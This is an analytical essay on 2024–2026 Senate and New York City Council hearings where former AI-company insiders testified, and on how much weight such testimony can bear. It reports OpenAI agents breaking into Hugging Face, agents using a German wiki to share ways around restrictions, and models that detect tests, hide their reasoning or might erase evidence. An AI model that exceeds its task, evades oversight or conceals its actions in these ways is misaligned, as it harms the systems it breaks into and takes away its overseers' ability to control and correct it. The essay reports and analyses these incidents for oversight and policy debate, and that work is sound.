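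OpenAI published a technical report in late August. METR and Redwood Research published a separate one at the company's invitation. Fortune (2026) highlighted the finding that OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were running the attack. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans called the incident an important moment for AI safety and a warning about more capable systems. He said the company had investigated extensively and published what it had learned, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

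OpenAI was much more open about this than about the 2023 break-in, which became public only after more than a year. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not legally required to publish this much detail. However, the outside investigation was small. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, had six days to examine the evidence, and their 91-page report covers one part of the affair.

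Other incidents were still coming to light. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes a separate group of agents that turned a German wiki into a message board for sharing answers and ways around restrictions. Investigators came to believe the same group had left messages on other sites, including a high school chemistry wiki. OpenAI said its wider review had found nothing as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

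Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed. He cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing, and said it had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception. Hawley opened an investigation the next day. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to safety information about OpenAI's models.

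### Coxon resigns and a senior colleague agrees with him

Hawley's letter also drew on a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

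*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. By his account, researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He concluded that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop this technology.

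Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger was speaking for himself. His reply supports Coxon's description of the technical problem, and it came from someone who still worked at Anthropic and had no grievance against it. It does not show that Anthropic had broken any promise. The two disagreed about what to do, and Coxon would not keep working under those conditions, while Hubinger stayed to work on the problem.

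Anthropic also conceded a good deal in its official statements. Its chief executive published an essay that month asking the industry to slow down. The company later warned investors that AI might pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the outcome is. But the company would find it hard to dismiss Coxon's fear as fantasy after telling investors about it.

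Senators were also seeking advice in private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders arranged a bipartisan meeting for 16 September. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google in 2023; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Speakers may be franker in private, but the public can't check what they say.

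### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley held the public hearing in a Homeland Security subcommittee that deals with disaster management. Its full title was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Of the five witnesses, only Kokotajlo was a former employee of a major AI developer. The others were Painter; Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers.

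Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. The company said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and wanted a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar". Three working days is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI could perhaps have offered someone else. As in 2024, nobody from the company was there to respond to the criticism senators heard.

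Kokotajlo forecast the future of AI at OpenAI until April 2024 and was running the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, when he testified. In his spoken statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he said he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely.

His main argument was about automating AI research. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies were trying to automate the rest of the research process. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, the people in charge would be like a board of directors whose company employs only AI. They would depend on the AI to explain what it was doing, while the work went faster and faster.

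He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he could not have seen most of this himself. But he quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he "barely" looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with his models' explanations. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, adds Anthropic's finding that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

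Kokotajlo then gave three reasons why developers would find it harder to notice when a model is pursuing the wrong goals:

- Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test. Drivers slow down for a speed camera they can see, so the camera reveals little about how they drive elsewhere.
- Models' written reasoning has given developers a decent view of their thinking, but he said this "golden era" seemed to be ending.
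- Models are becoming better than people at hacking, so they might be able to erase the evidence of what they have done.

The Hugging Face attack supported part of this argument. Kokotajlo said that the agents had apparently gone through some alignment training and scored reasonably on tests of their behaviour, yet they did things they knew were outside their task. However, OpenAI found out, and the outside researchers could reconstruct much of what happened from the messages. Kokotajlo's worst case, in which more capable agents hide everything, was a forecast.

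He described the attacking swarm as "about a thousand strong". That is about right for the number of agents on the message board but somewhat high for the number that took part in the break-in, which was roughly 700. Whether automated companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger, as he claimed, depends on how much computing power they can get.

### Open the records and slow the research

Kokotajlo's first request to Congress was for much more openness. He said that there had been several rogue swarms and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems, but that METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident, for six days. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The six-day figure matches Platformer's account, and the German wiki shows that there was more than one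 swarm.

*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that he wanted developers to disclose to outsiders their incident records and how much computing power they used for alignment and control research. The computing figure would have helped settle the argument over the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team.

His second, more radical request was to cut the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development, for example to 10%. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way. At 10%, a company with 1,000 chips would use 100 of them for this research instead of 500. The 400 chips freed up could serve customers, lower prices or support safety research.

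A rule like this would slow the race even if no one could agree on which models are dangerous. But a regulator would have to decide what counts as research to make AI more capable. Teaching a model to check its own work, for example, could make it both safer and more powerful, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify such work as safety research. Kokotajlo suggested judging the result instead, by checking whether companies' progress towards automated research had visibly slowed. His second request therefore depends on his first, because outsiders would need to be able to measure that progress.

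### What the outside evaluators added

Painter was the better witness to what the agents did because METR had examined the records of the attack, while Kokotajlo's old colleagues could only have told him what they were willing or allowed to repeat. Painter told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also asked for more public disclosure about incidents and the most advanced models' abilities, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

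METR was limited too, because OpenAI had chosen whom to invite and what to show them. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knew how common such incidents were because companies might never report many of them.

Hobbhahn said that researchers had already seen models "scheming", or knowingly deceiving people, and he called the recent incidents "warning shots". He wanted the law to require embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. Under such a rule, outsiders might have seen the agents' behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a team that arrives for six days after an attack can only explain it.

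Apollo's business is testing and monitoring AI, so Hobbhahn's recommendations could bring it work. That does not make them wrong, and Toner, who did not run an auditing company, had asked for a profession of outside auditors in 2024.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly understand. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had studied an OpenAI model a year earlier whose written reasoning was partly not in English and could not be fully understood. A second model might be trained to translate it, but he called that a "very brittle solution".

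His answer weakens OpenAI's 2024 argument that written reasoning would make models easier to monitor. But the method may still work, since he described only one model and people could read part of its reasoning.

The other two witnesses focused more on existing law and existing attacks. Ohm said people could already sue developers for negligence or defective products, but criminal hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. He recommended strict liability for serious harm, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. An AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, had failed because the utility had taken a basic precaution. His evidence suggests that ordinary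 security can still stop some of these attacks, although many small American utilities lack the staff and money for it.

Hawley focused more on liability than on extinction, which he said he was unsure about. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. He attacked companies for seeking an antitrust exemption while wanting to write the rules themselves. The day before, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the breach, asking a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

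### Would China slow down too?

The senators disagreed, not simply along party lines, about how American limits would affect competition with China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, also stressed the need to stay competitive. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could leave the United States behind if China did not accept similar limits.

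Gallego questioned whether China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents "go crazy" in its economy. Toner had told senators in 2024 that China was already regulating AI quite heavily.

Gallego's argument is persuasive about products, since the Chinese government has strong reasons to prevent software from disrupting its economy. It is weaker about research inside laboratories. A government can keep agents away from the public and still encourage its companies to build more capable ones, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, not from a product on sale. Ernst's argument assumes that any restriction would make the United States lose its lead, but some of the witnesses' proposals, such as reporting incidents, would hardly slow a company down. The argument applies much better to Kokotajlo's proposal to cut research computing.

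Kokotajlo thought slower American research could also slow China's progress, according to LaCasse. That is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers copy or steal American advances, but less so where they make their own.

### The same witness and the companies in New York

Five days later, on 5 October, Kokotajlo gave much the same warning to the New York City Council, where the companies also had to answer questions. The council held the hearing as a Committee of the Whole, its first since 2022, which meant all 51 members could take part. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over more than ten hours.

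The council's speaker, Julie Menin, was promoting a package of AI bills and had publicly asked whistleblowers to come forward. Coxon testified voluntarily. The council rarely issues subpoenas, but it subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. A subpoena can help even a willing witness, because a former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement is usually safer answering a legal order than volunteering.

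Menin's office also threatened companies with subpoenas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after being warned, while Meta had already accepted. The council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, which had not replied to its requests. On the morning of the hearing, Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that SpaceXAI had responded to the subpoena but would probably not send anyone.

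Coxon went further than in his resignation post. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that "on the current path" people would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could end in human extinction. He also said that he had been trying to "automate" himself near the end of his time at Anthropic, that AI wrote most of the code at the AI companies, and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore".

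The second claim is more useful to a legislator than the first, because a regulator could check it. An inspector could ask for a sample of recent code changes and find out how many a person had read, and how closely. The second claim also matches what Selsam had written about his own habits at OpenAI. Coxon's "more likely than not" is a personal judgement, and there is no accepted method for testing it.

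Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Turner's and Coxon's estimates are not directly comparable with Hubinger's, because Hubinger was estimating the chance of human extinction within ten years, while Coxon was estimating the chance of losing control if nothing changed. People could lose control of AI without dying out, so Hubinger might believe that losing control was much more likely than 10%. All three estimates came from people who built these systems and thought the danger was far too large to ignore.

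Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took "days" to find out about the attack on Hugging Face. He may have understated the delay, which Fortune reported as a week.

### Turner and Google's contract with the Pentagon

Turner gave the most specific account of trying to change a company from within. He left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after Google signed a Pentagon contract he had opposed. He told the council that the contract came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying".

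Turner had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of suggested contract language and oversight measures. By his account, Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who "never finished evaluating" them before Google signed. Turner said he had felt ashamed of Hassabis and of working at Google.

This resembles Mitchell's complaint that companies exclude responsible AI staff from critical decisions. Turner reached the right person and was heard to some extent, but the company made its decision before the review was over. He named the people involved and said what he had sent them, so Google could easily confirm or deny most of his account. A Google spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg before the hearing.

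Turner's description of the contract is harder to assess without its text. Even a contract with no restrictions would be subject to American surveillance law and the military's rules on weapons. Google might reasonably think that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use military technology. Turner objected that a supplier should add its own limits, and he had drafted some. His testimony therefore shows that Google did not wait for an employee's proposal, but it does not show that Google ignored a warning about an unsafe model.

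### "I don't know"

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other companies sent policy executives: Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, Alice Friend of Google, and Shane Cahill of Meta.

At a City Council hearing, Menin asked four AI companies how likely their products were to kill everyone and what they were doing about it. Their answers gave Clark (2026) its title, *'I don't know'*. None of the companies could quantify the worst-case risk, according to Stan (2026), *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*. Local coverage was critical, judging by the headline of McDonough (2026), *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*.

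Graham's answer was embarrassing but probably honest. The former insiders gave numbers because they were speaking for themselves. A company that gave a number would have to defend it to investors, courts and regulators, without established science to support it. If Graham had said 10%, as Hubinger did in September, the council would not have learned much more about whether Anthropic's precautions were working.

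A better question for the companies might have been what evidence would make them stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly answers this, and the company paused some training in August. Legislators can check that kind of answer against what a company later does, which they can't do with a probability of extinction. "I don't know" is also a good argument for outside testing, since a company that can't estimate a risk is in a poor position to assure the public that it is small.

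### What the council's bills would do

One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers who report a violation by an AI company part of any fine or penalty that New York then recovers from the company. Another would allow people harmed by an AI system to sue its developer in some circumstances. A third would require outside validation of certain systems before anyone could deploy them in the city.

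The reward goes further than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress, which would compensate workers only if their employer punished them. But the reward depends on the company having broken a rule, so by itself it would not help an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. The validation bill could partly fix this by making a skipped check a violation, much as SB 53 does in California.

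None of this would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a city has little power over what a company tests in its own data centres. The validation rule would matter more for finished products, because few developers would want to give up the New York market. They might also go to court to argue that such rules belong to the state or federal government.

The bills were still proposals at the time of the hearing, and the council does not appear to have passed any by early December 2026. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) presents the hearing as part of a wider move by local governments to respond to safety concerns. So far, the hearing's main result is a public record of the companies and their former employees answering the same legislators on the same day. The Senate has not yet produced such a record.

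### How the testimony changed after 2024

The 2024 witnesses mostly warned about things that might happen. Saunders feared that someone would steal a dangerous model or that OpenAI would miss a dangerous ability before releasing a model. In 2026 the main concern was AI that acted against its developer's wishes during testing, and the witnesses could describe a case that OpenAI had confirmed. The forecasts also became more alarming. Saunders had given a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, while Kokotajlo thought companies had an even chance of automating AI research in little more than two years.

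The range of subjects narrowed. Mitchell and Harris spent much of the 2024 hearing on biased systems, fake nude pictures and election deepfakes, while the 2026 Senate panel was mainly about rogue agents and cyberattacks. Those everyday harms continued, and the hearing with Sattizahn and Savage dealt with some of them. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also raised fraud and harm to children at the 2026 hearing. But no witness on Hawley's panel was there to speak for people whom ordinary AI products had already hurt.

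In 2024 all four witnesses relied on what they had seen or heard at companies they had left. In 2026 the Senate also had other sources of inside information. It could compare Kokotajlo's account with that of an outside group that had examined OpenAI's records, and with public statements by people such as Hubinger and Selsam. These comparisons made it easier to distinguish his reports from his predictions.

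The companies' answers changed more in tone than in form. In 2024 OpenAI insisted that it "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o. In 2026 it published a detailed account of its failure, called the breach a warning and agreed there should be a federal law. But it still chose how much outsiders could see, and it dismissed three safety researchers around the time of the New York hearing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the researchers also asked him to keep OpenAI's pause on training in place until there was independent oversight.

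Congress does not seem to have heard public testimony from former AI company staff again before early December. Members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at a series of hearings that week (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Warnings from inside the companies continued to reach legislators through the press. In late November, senior Democrats called for new restrictions after Axios reported on internal safety alarms at leading developers (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). News reports can reach Congress faster than hearings, but their sources are not under oath, and senators cannot question them about what they saw firsthand.

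## How much weight can insider testimony bear?

Neither Saunders nor Toner was at OpenAI in 2024 when the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. That launch became the best-known example of the hurried testing they described. They could tell senators how OpenAI had behaved earlier, but the people who took part in the GPT-4o tests had spoken only to reporters, anonymously.

### What the witnesses saw, heard and predicted

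Judges often stop witnesses from repeating what someone else said, because the other side can't question that person. Senate committees aren't bound by this rule, so a witness can move from memory to newspaper reports to forecasts in a single answer. The table separates the main statements in Hendrix's transcript and the written testimony.

| Witness | Saw or experienced | Repeated from others | Predicted |
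|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, on OpenAI's board until November 2023 | How "fragile" OpenAI's internal safeguards were when money was at stake | Microsoft's test in India; the GPT-4o launch; Madry's move; employees who wanted outside rules | Human-level AI within a decade or two is "a real possibility" |
| Saunders, at OpenAI until February 2024 | Security gaps that would have let him take GPT-4; the exit contract; his team's shortage of proven methods | o1's test results; the end of the Superalignment team | At least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years; OpenAI would probably not be ready |
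| Mitchell, at Google until February 2021 | Little interest in her methods for finding harmful material in training data; no guidance on when she could report a danger | Friends at other large companies who had similar trouble getting developers to think ahead | Legal goals might encourage research, a view she called perhaps naive |
| Harris, at Facebook and Meta until 2023 | Lobbyists asking California legislators to replace "shall" with "may" | Twitter's job cuts; the story of the bear; an acquaintance's remark about promotion | Live audio deepfakes that talk to millions of people at once |

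Some statements are hard to classify as firsthand or secondhand. Toner was on OpenAI's board when Microsoft tested its chatbot in India, so she may have known directly that the safety board had not approved the test. But her duty of confidentiality limited her to what the press had already reported, so her testimony added few facts. It did show senators that a former director was willing to repeat those reports under oath.

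Saunders worked on alignment research, and he did not say whether he had attended meetings about release dates or heard about them from colleagues. On security, he could know firsthand that he had a way around the access controls, but "hundreds" was his estimate of how many other people could have used it.

Second-hand testimony can be better evidence than a first-hand account when its source is public. Saunders based his statement about o1 and biological threats on OpenAI's published tests, which senators could look up, but they had only his word for the security gaps.

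First-hand knowledge also goes out of date. By the time Saunders described OpenAI's exit contract, the company had dropped its harshest terms for most people. Mitchell had left Google three and a half years before she testified, though she still worked in the industry. Her account of promotion may have been less outdated than a description of Google's models would have been, because companies replace models much faster than they change how they reward people.

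### What the oath adds

Two federal laws cover false testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024). The perjury law applies to sworn statements, and the other makes it a crime to lie to a congressional investigation or review even without an oath. Each normally carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the statement could have influenced the committee and that the witness knew it was false, so a witness who is confused or misremembers commits no crime.

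The oath adds the most credibility to statements about a witness's own experience and the least to predictions about AGI. Saunders would have risked prison if he had invented the security gaps. He overstated o1's result at the programming olympiad, but that would be a crime only if he had known he was wrong. Forecasts carry even less legal risk, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did not believe the forecast when making it.

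A witness can also evade a question without committing perjury. In *Bronston v. United States*, a businessman testifying at a bankruptcy hearing was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but he had also had an account himself, and a jury convicted him of perjury. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 1973 because his answer was literally true, and said that the remedy for evasive answers was more precise questioning.

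AI companies' assurances have the same problem. An executive could truthfully swear to "extensive testing" no matter how long the tests took, so a senator would have to ask how many days they lasted.

Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare. The Daily Signal's *Before Fauci, Here Are 8 Others Accused of Lying to Congress* quotes a 2007 law review article by P.J. Meitl, who found that only six people had been convicted of perjury or related charges concerning Congress in sixty years. Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013) recounts that the government later spent several million dollars trying to convict the baseball star Roger Clemens of lying about steroids. The case ended in a mistrial and then an acquittal. Holland & Knight's *Submitting a False Statement to Congress* also calls prosecutions rare but notes a guilty plea in New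 York.

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to pursue such charges. In September 2025, prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee five years earlier, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts Former FBI Director*. Comey's lawyers argued that the question was ambiguous, that his answers were literally true and that the prosecution was political. The court dismissed the charges, according to *Prosecution of James Comey* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

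A witness has little reason to expect prison for distorting the truth. But a former OpenAI employee had a more immediate reason to be careful, because the company had the records and could have exposed an invented story.

### Knowledge and interest

Insiders are valuable mainly because they know things that outsiders can't easily find out. The Right to Warn letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony, argues that AI companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with only "weak obligations" to share some of it with governments and none to share it with the public. Senators could read OpenAI's public report on o1, but they probably needed an employee to tell them about a gap in the company's access controls.

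Hawley trusted the witnesses partly because they had less money at stake than executives. People who criticise a former employer may lose money if they still hold its shares. But none of the senators asked the witnesses what they owned or who paid them. Harris had a professional stake in regulation, since two bills he had helped draft were awaiting the California governor's signature when he testified.

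The witnesses' concessions, such as Toner's partial defence of Altman and Harris's praise for TikTok, are evidence of their good faith. Someone who only wanted to damage these companies or please the senators would probably have left these concessions out.

### Friendly questions

No company was on the panel to dispute a date or supply missing context, and the senators mostly asked the witnesses to expand on their statements. Hawley, for example, called Toner's written remarks on China "very important and helpful" and asked her to say more about them.

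Kennedy came closest to cross-examining the witnesses. He usefully challenged the proposals with questions about licensing and liability, but he did not test anyone's account of what had happened inside a company.

Senators could have improved the record with a few sceptical questions. They could have asked Saunders why he didn't mention that o1's gold-medal score relied on extra attempts, a fact OpenAI had already published. They could also have asked when he discovered the security gaps, whether he reported them and how long OpenAI took to respond. Honest answers might have made his testimony more damaging to the company.

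Party conflict often produces this kind of scepticism. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, argues that partisanship and close competition for power shape what information legislators collect. In September 2024 the subcommittee's senior members from both parties agreed, which made a law more plausible but left nobody with a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the testimony.

### The critics' case

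People who leave a company over safety are not typical of its staff. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless and the other 950 think it is careful. If ten of the 50 resign and speak out, a committee could fill a panel with them and hear every witness call the company reckless, even though 95% of the staff disagree. Saunders said that "a lot of people" at OpenAI talked about forecasts like his, but the senators had no survey or other way to find out how many.

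Critics can also point to the witnesses' connections. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for AI safety work, before she joined Georgetown. Harris advised a group that campaigned for technology laws. Former insiders may gain attention, jobs or donations from a frightening forecast, and the Senate is unlikely to invite someone who says that the danger is modest and the company fairly careful.

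These arguments became more prominent in 2026. Within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), which raised questions about his departure. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to complain about his "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno cited both Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Moreno also objected that the warnings did not tell Americans how AI could defend against the threats it might create.

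The argument about selection is strong when a witness claims to speak for colleagues or estimates a risk, but much weaker when the witness reports a specific fact. Whether OpenAI had a gap in its access controls doesn't depend on how unusual Saunders was among its employees. A witness's funding is a reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false.

Selection also affects who stays silent. Current employees have salaries and shares to protect and are bound by confidentiality agreements, and some may agree with the leavers without saying so. Some current employees signed the Right to Warn letter alongside former ones. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon's description of the danger, and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him".

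Moreno treated those statements as further evidence of alarmism, but they also make it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. Amodei was preparing to sell shares in a company that investors were discussing valuing at almost $2 trillion. Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest while warning that the product might lead to their extinction. If such warnings put investors off, they went against Amodei's financial interest and are more believable for that reason. But some investors may take a warning about a powerful product as a reason to buy. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI, so agreement within Anthropic is weak evidence of what people at Google or Meta think.

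The September 2024 witnesses also made similar proposals despite having very different worries. Harris, who worked on everyday harms, found "almost no disagreement" about policy with researchers who feared extinction, and Mitchell doubted that AGI was a sensible goal. Critics therefore can't attribute the whole panel's support for rules to a desire to make AGI sound imminent.

The witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the senators had picked them at random. Two witnesses can also agree that companies need auditors without either confirming the other's account of OpenAI or Google.

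### What research shows about witnesses

The largest study of congressional witnesses, *How Are Politicians Informed?*, covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Ban, Park and You sorted the witnesses into 18 types by matching their employers and organisations against lists of lobbying clients, political donors, government agencies and other groups. Federal officials made up about 25% of the witnesses with a known affiliation. Companies, trade associations and agricultural groups together made up about 17%, and think tanks and universities 8%.

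The subcommittee's hearings on AI had relied much more on business. In Leach's list, serving technology executives filled 47% of the witness places at the first five hearings. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a panel of former insiders partly corrected an imbalance. Leach's wider complaint about the 15 hours of testimony was that it lacked people without ties to the technology industry, and the panel did not add any.

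Ban and colleagues also compared hearings about a particular bill with hearings that had no bill. When there was no bill, committees invited more officials, academics and think-tank researchers, who tend to provide more analysis of how a policy would work. For hearings about a bill, they invited more witnesses from unions, trade associations and membership groups. The researchers think this is because a chair who has not yet taken a position wants to learn, while a chair with a bill wants to build support for it.

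At the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had a framework but no bill to defend, so they could both learn about OpenAI's practices and gather support for a position they already held.

The study can't show whether former insiders are more reliable than other witnesses, because none of its 18 witness types covers former employees. Toner would probably count as a researcher because she worked at Georgetown. Affiliation is also a poor guide to accuracy, since a university professor can still repeat a rumour.

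Congress had more help judging technical claims until 1995, when Republican leaders closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science and new technologies. Ban and colleagues compared committees before and after the closure, grouping them by how much they had relied on information from inside Congress. The committees that had relied on it most invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the office closed. The researchers had expected the loss of in-house experts to affect how committees sought outside advice, and in this case Congress lost some outside expertise as well.

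Evidence that hearings change laws is harder to interpret. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research and case studies in which information from hearings affected what bills said and whether they passed, as well as work on how witnesses' disagreements about the nature of a problem can affect the outcome. But chairs often hold hearings on subjects they already want to legislate on, and they choose many of the witnesses. If a law follows, it is hard to tell whether the testimony persuaded members or the chair arranged both the testimony and the law.

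Researchers have also begun to study how members of Congress question witnesses. *C-QUERI* (2025) pairs members' questions with witnesses' answers to test whether party and majority status affect either. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, uses hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to study how members treat expert witnesses. Such work could show whether the friendly questioning in September 2024 was unusual.

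### Better ways to check

Committees can subpoena records, which could settle many of the first-hand claims. To check what Saunders said about security, a committee could ask OpenAI for its reports on access-control weaknesses between 2021 and early 2024, including when staff found and fixed each one. For GPT-4o, it could ask when each test began and ended, and what employees told the Safety Advisory Group. A company could reasonably want senators and their staff to read these records in private, because a description of an old weakness might help an attacker.

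Documents can't show what nobody wrote down, so the committee would also need to question people who were there. The subcommittee could have called Altman back, or asked OpenAI to send the executives who agreed on the GPT-4o timetable, and put the same questions to them and to Saunders under oath. The New York City Council came close to this in October 2026, when companies and former employees appeared on the same day. Company witnesses would have lawyers and prepared answers, so the questions would have to be narrow enough to rule out a literally true but misleading reply like Bronston's.

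Independent auditors are better placed to check claims about current practice than former employees, who can no longer observe it. Toner described such auditors as a "middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency", because a company can show them confidential material without publishing it. They could watch a test, repeat it and see whether a longer test gives a different result. But the auditors would need to choose what to examine, since a company that picks the evidence can keep its worst problems out of the audit.

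None of these methods would show whether a forecast is correct. Toner wrote that there was no "high-quality, neutral methodology" for deciding between experts' views of AI progress. Senators could at least ask each forecaster to define the event, give a date and a probability, and name the evidence that would change their mind. Saunders gave a probability and an approximate date, but nobody asked him what would count as "catastrophically dangerous".
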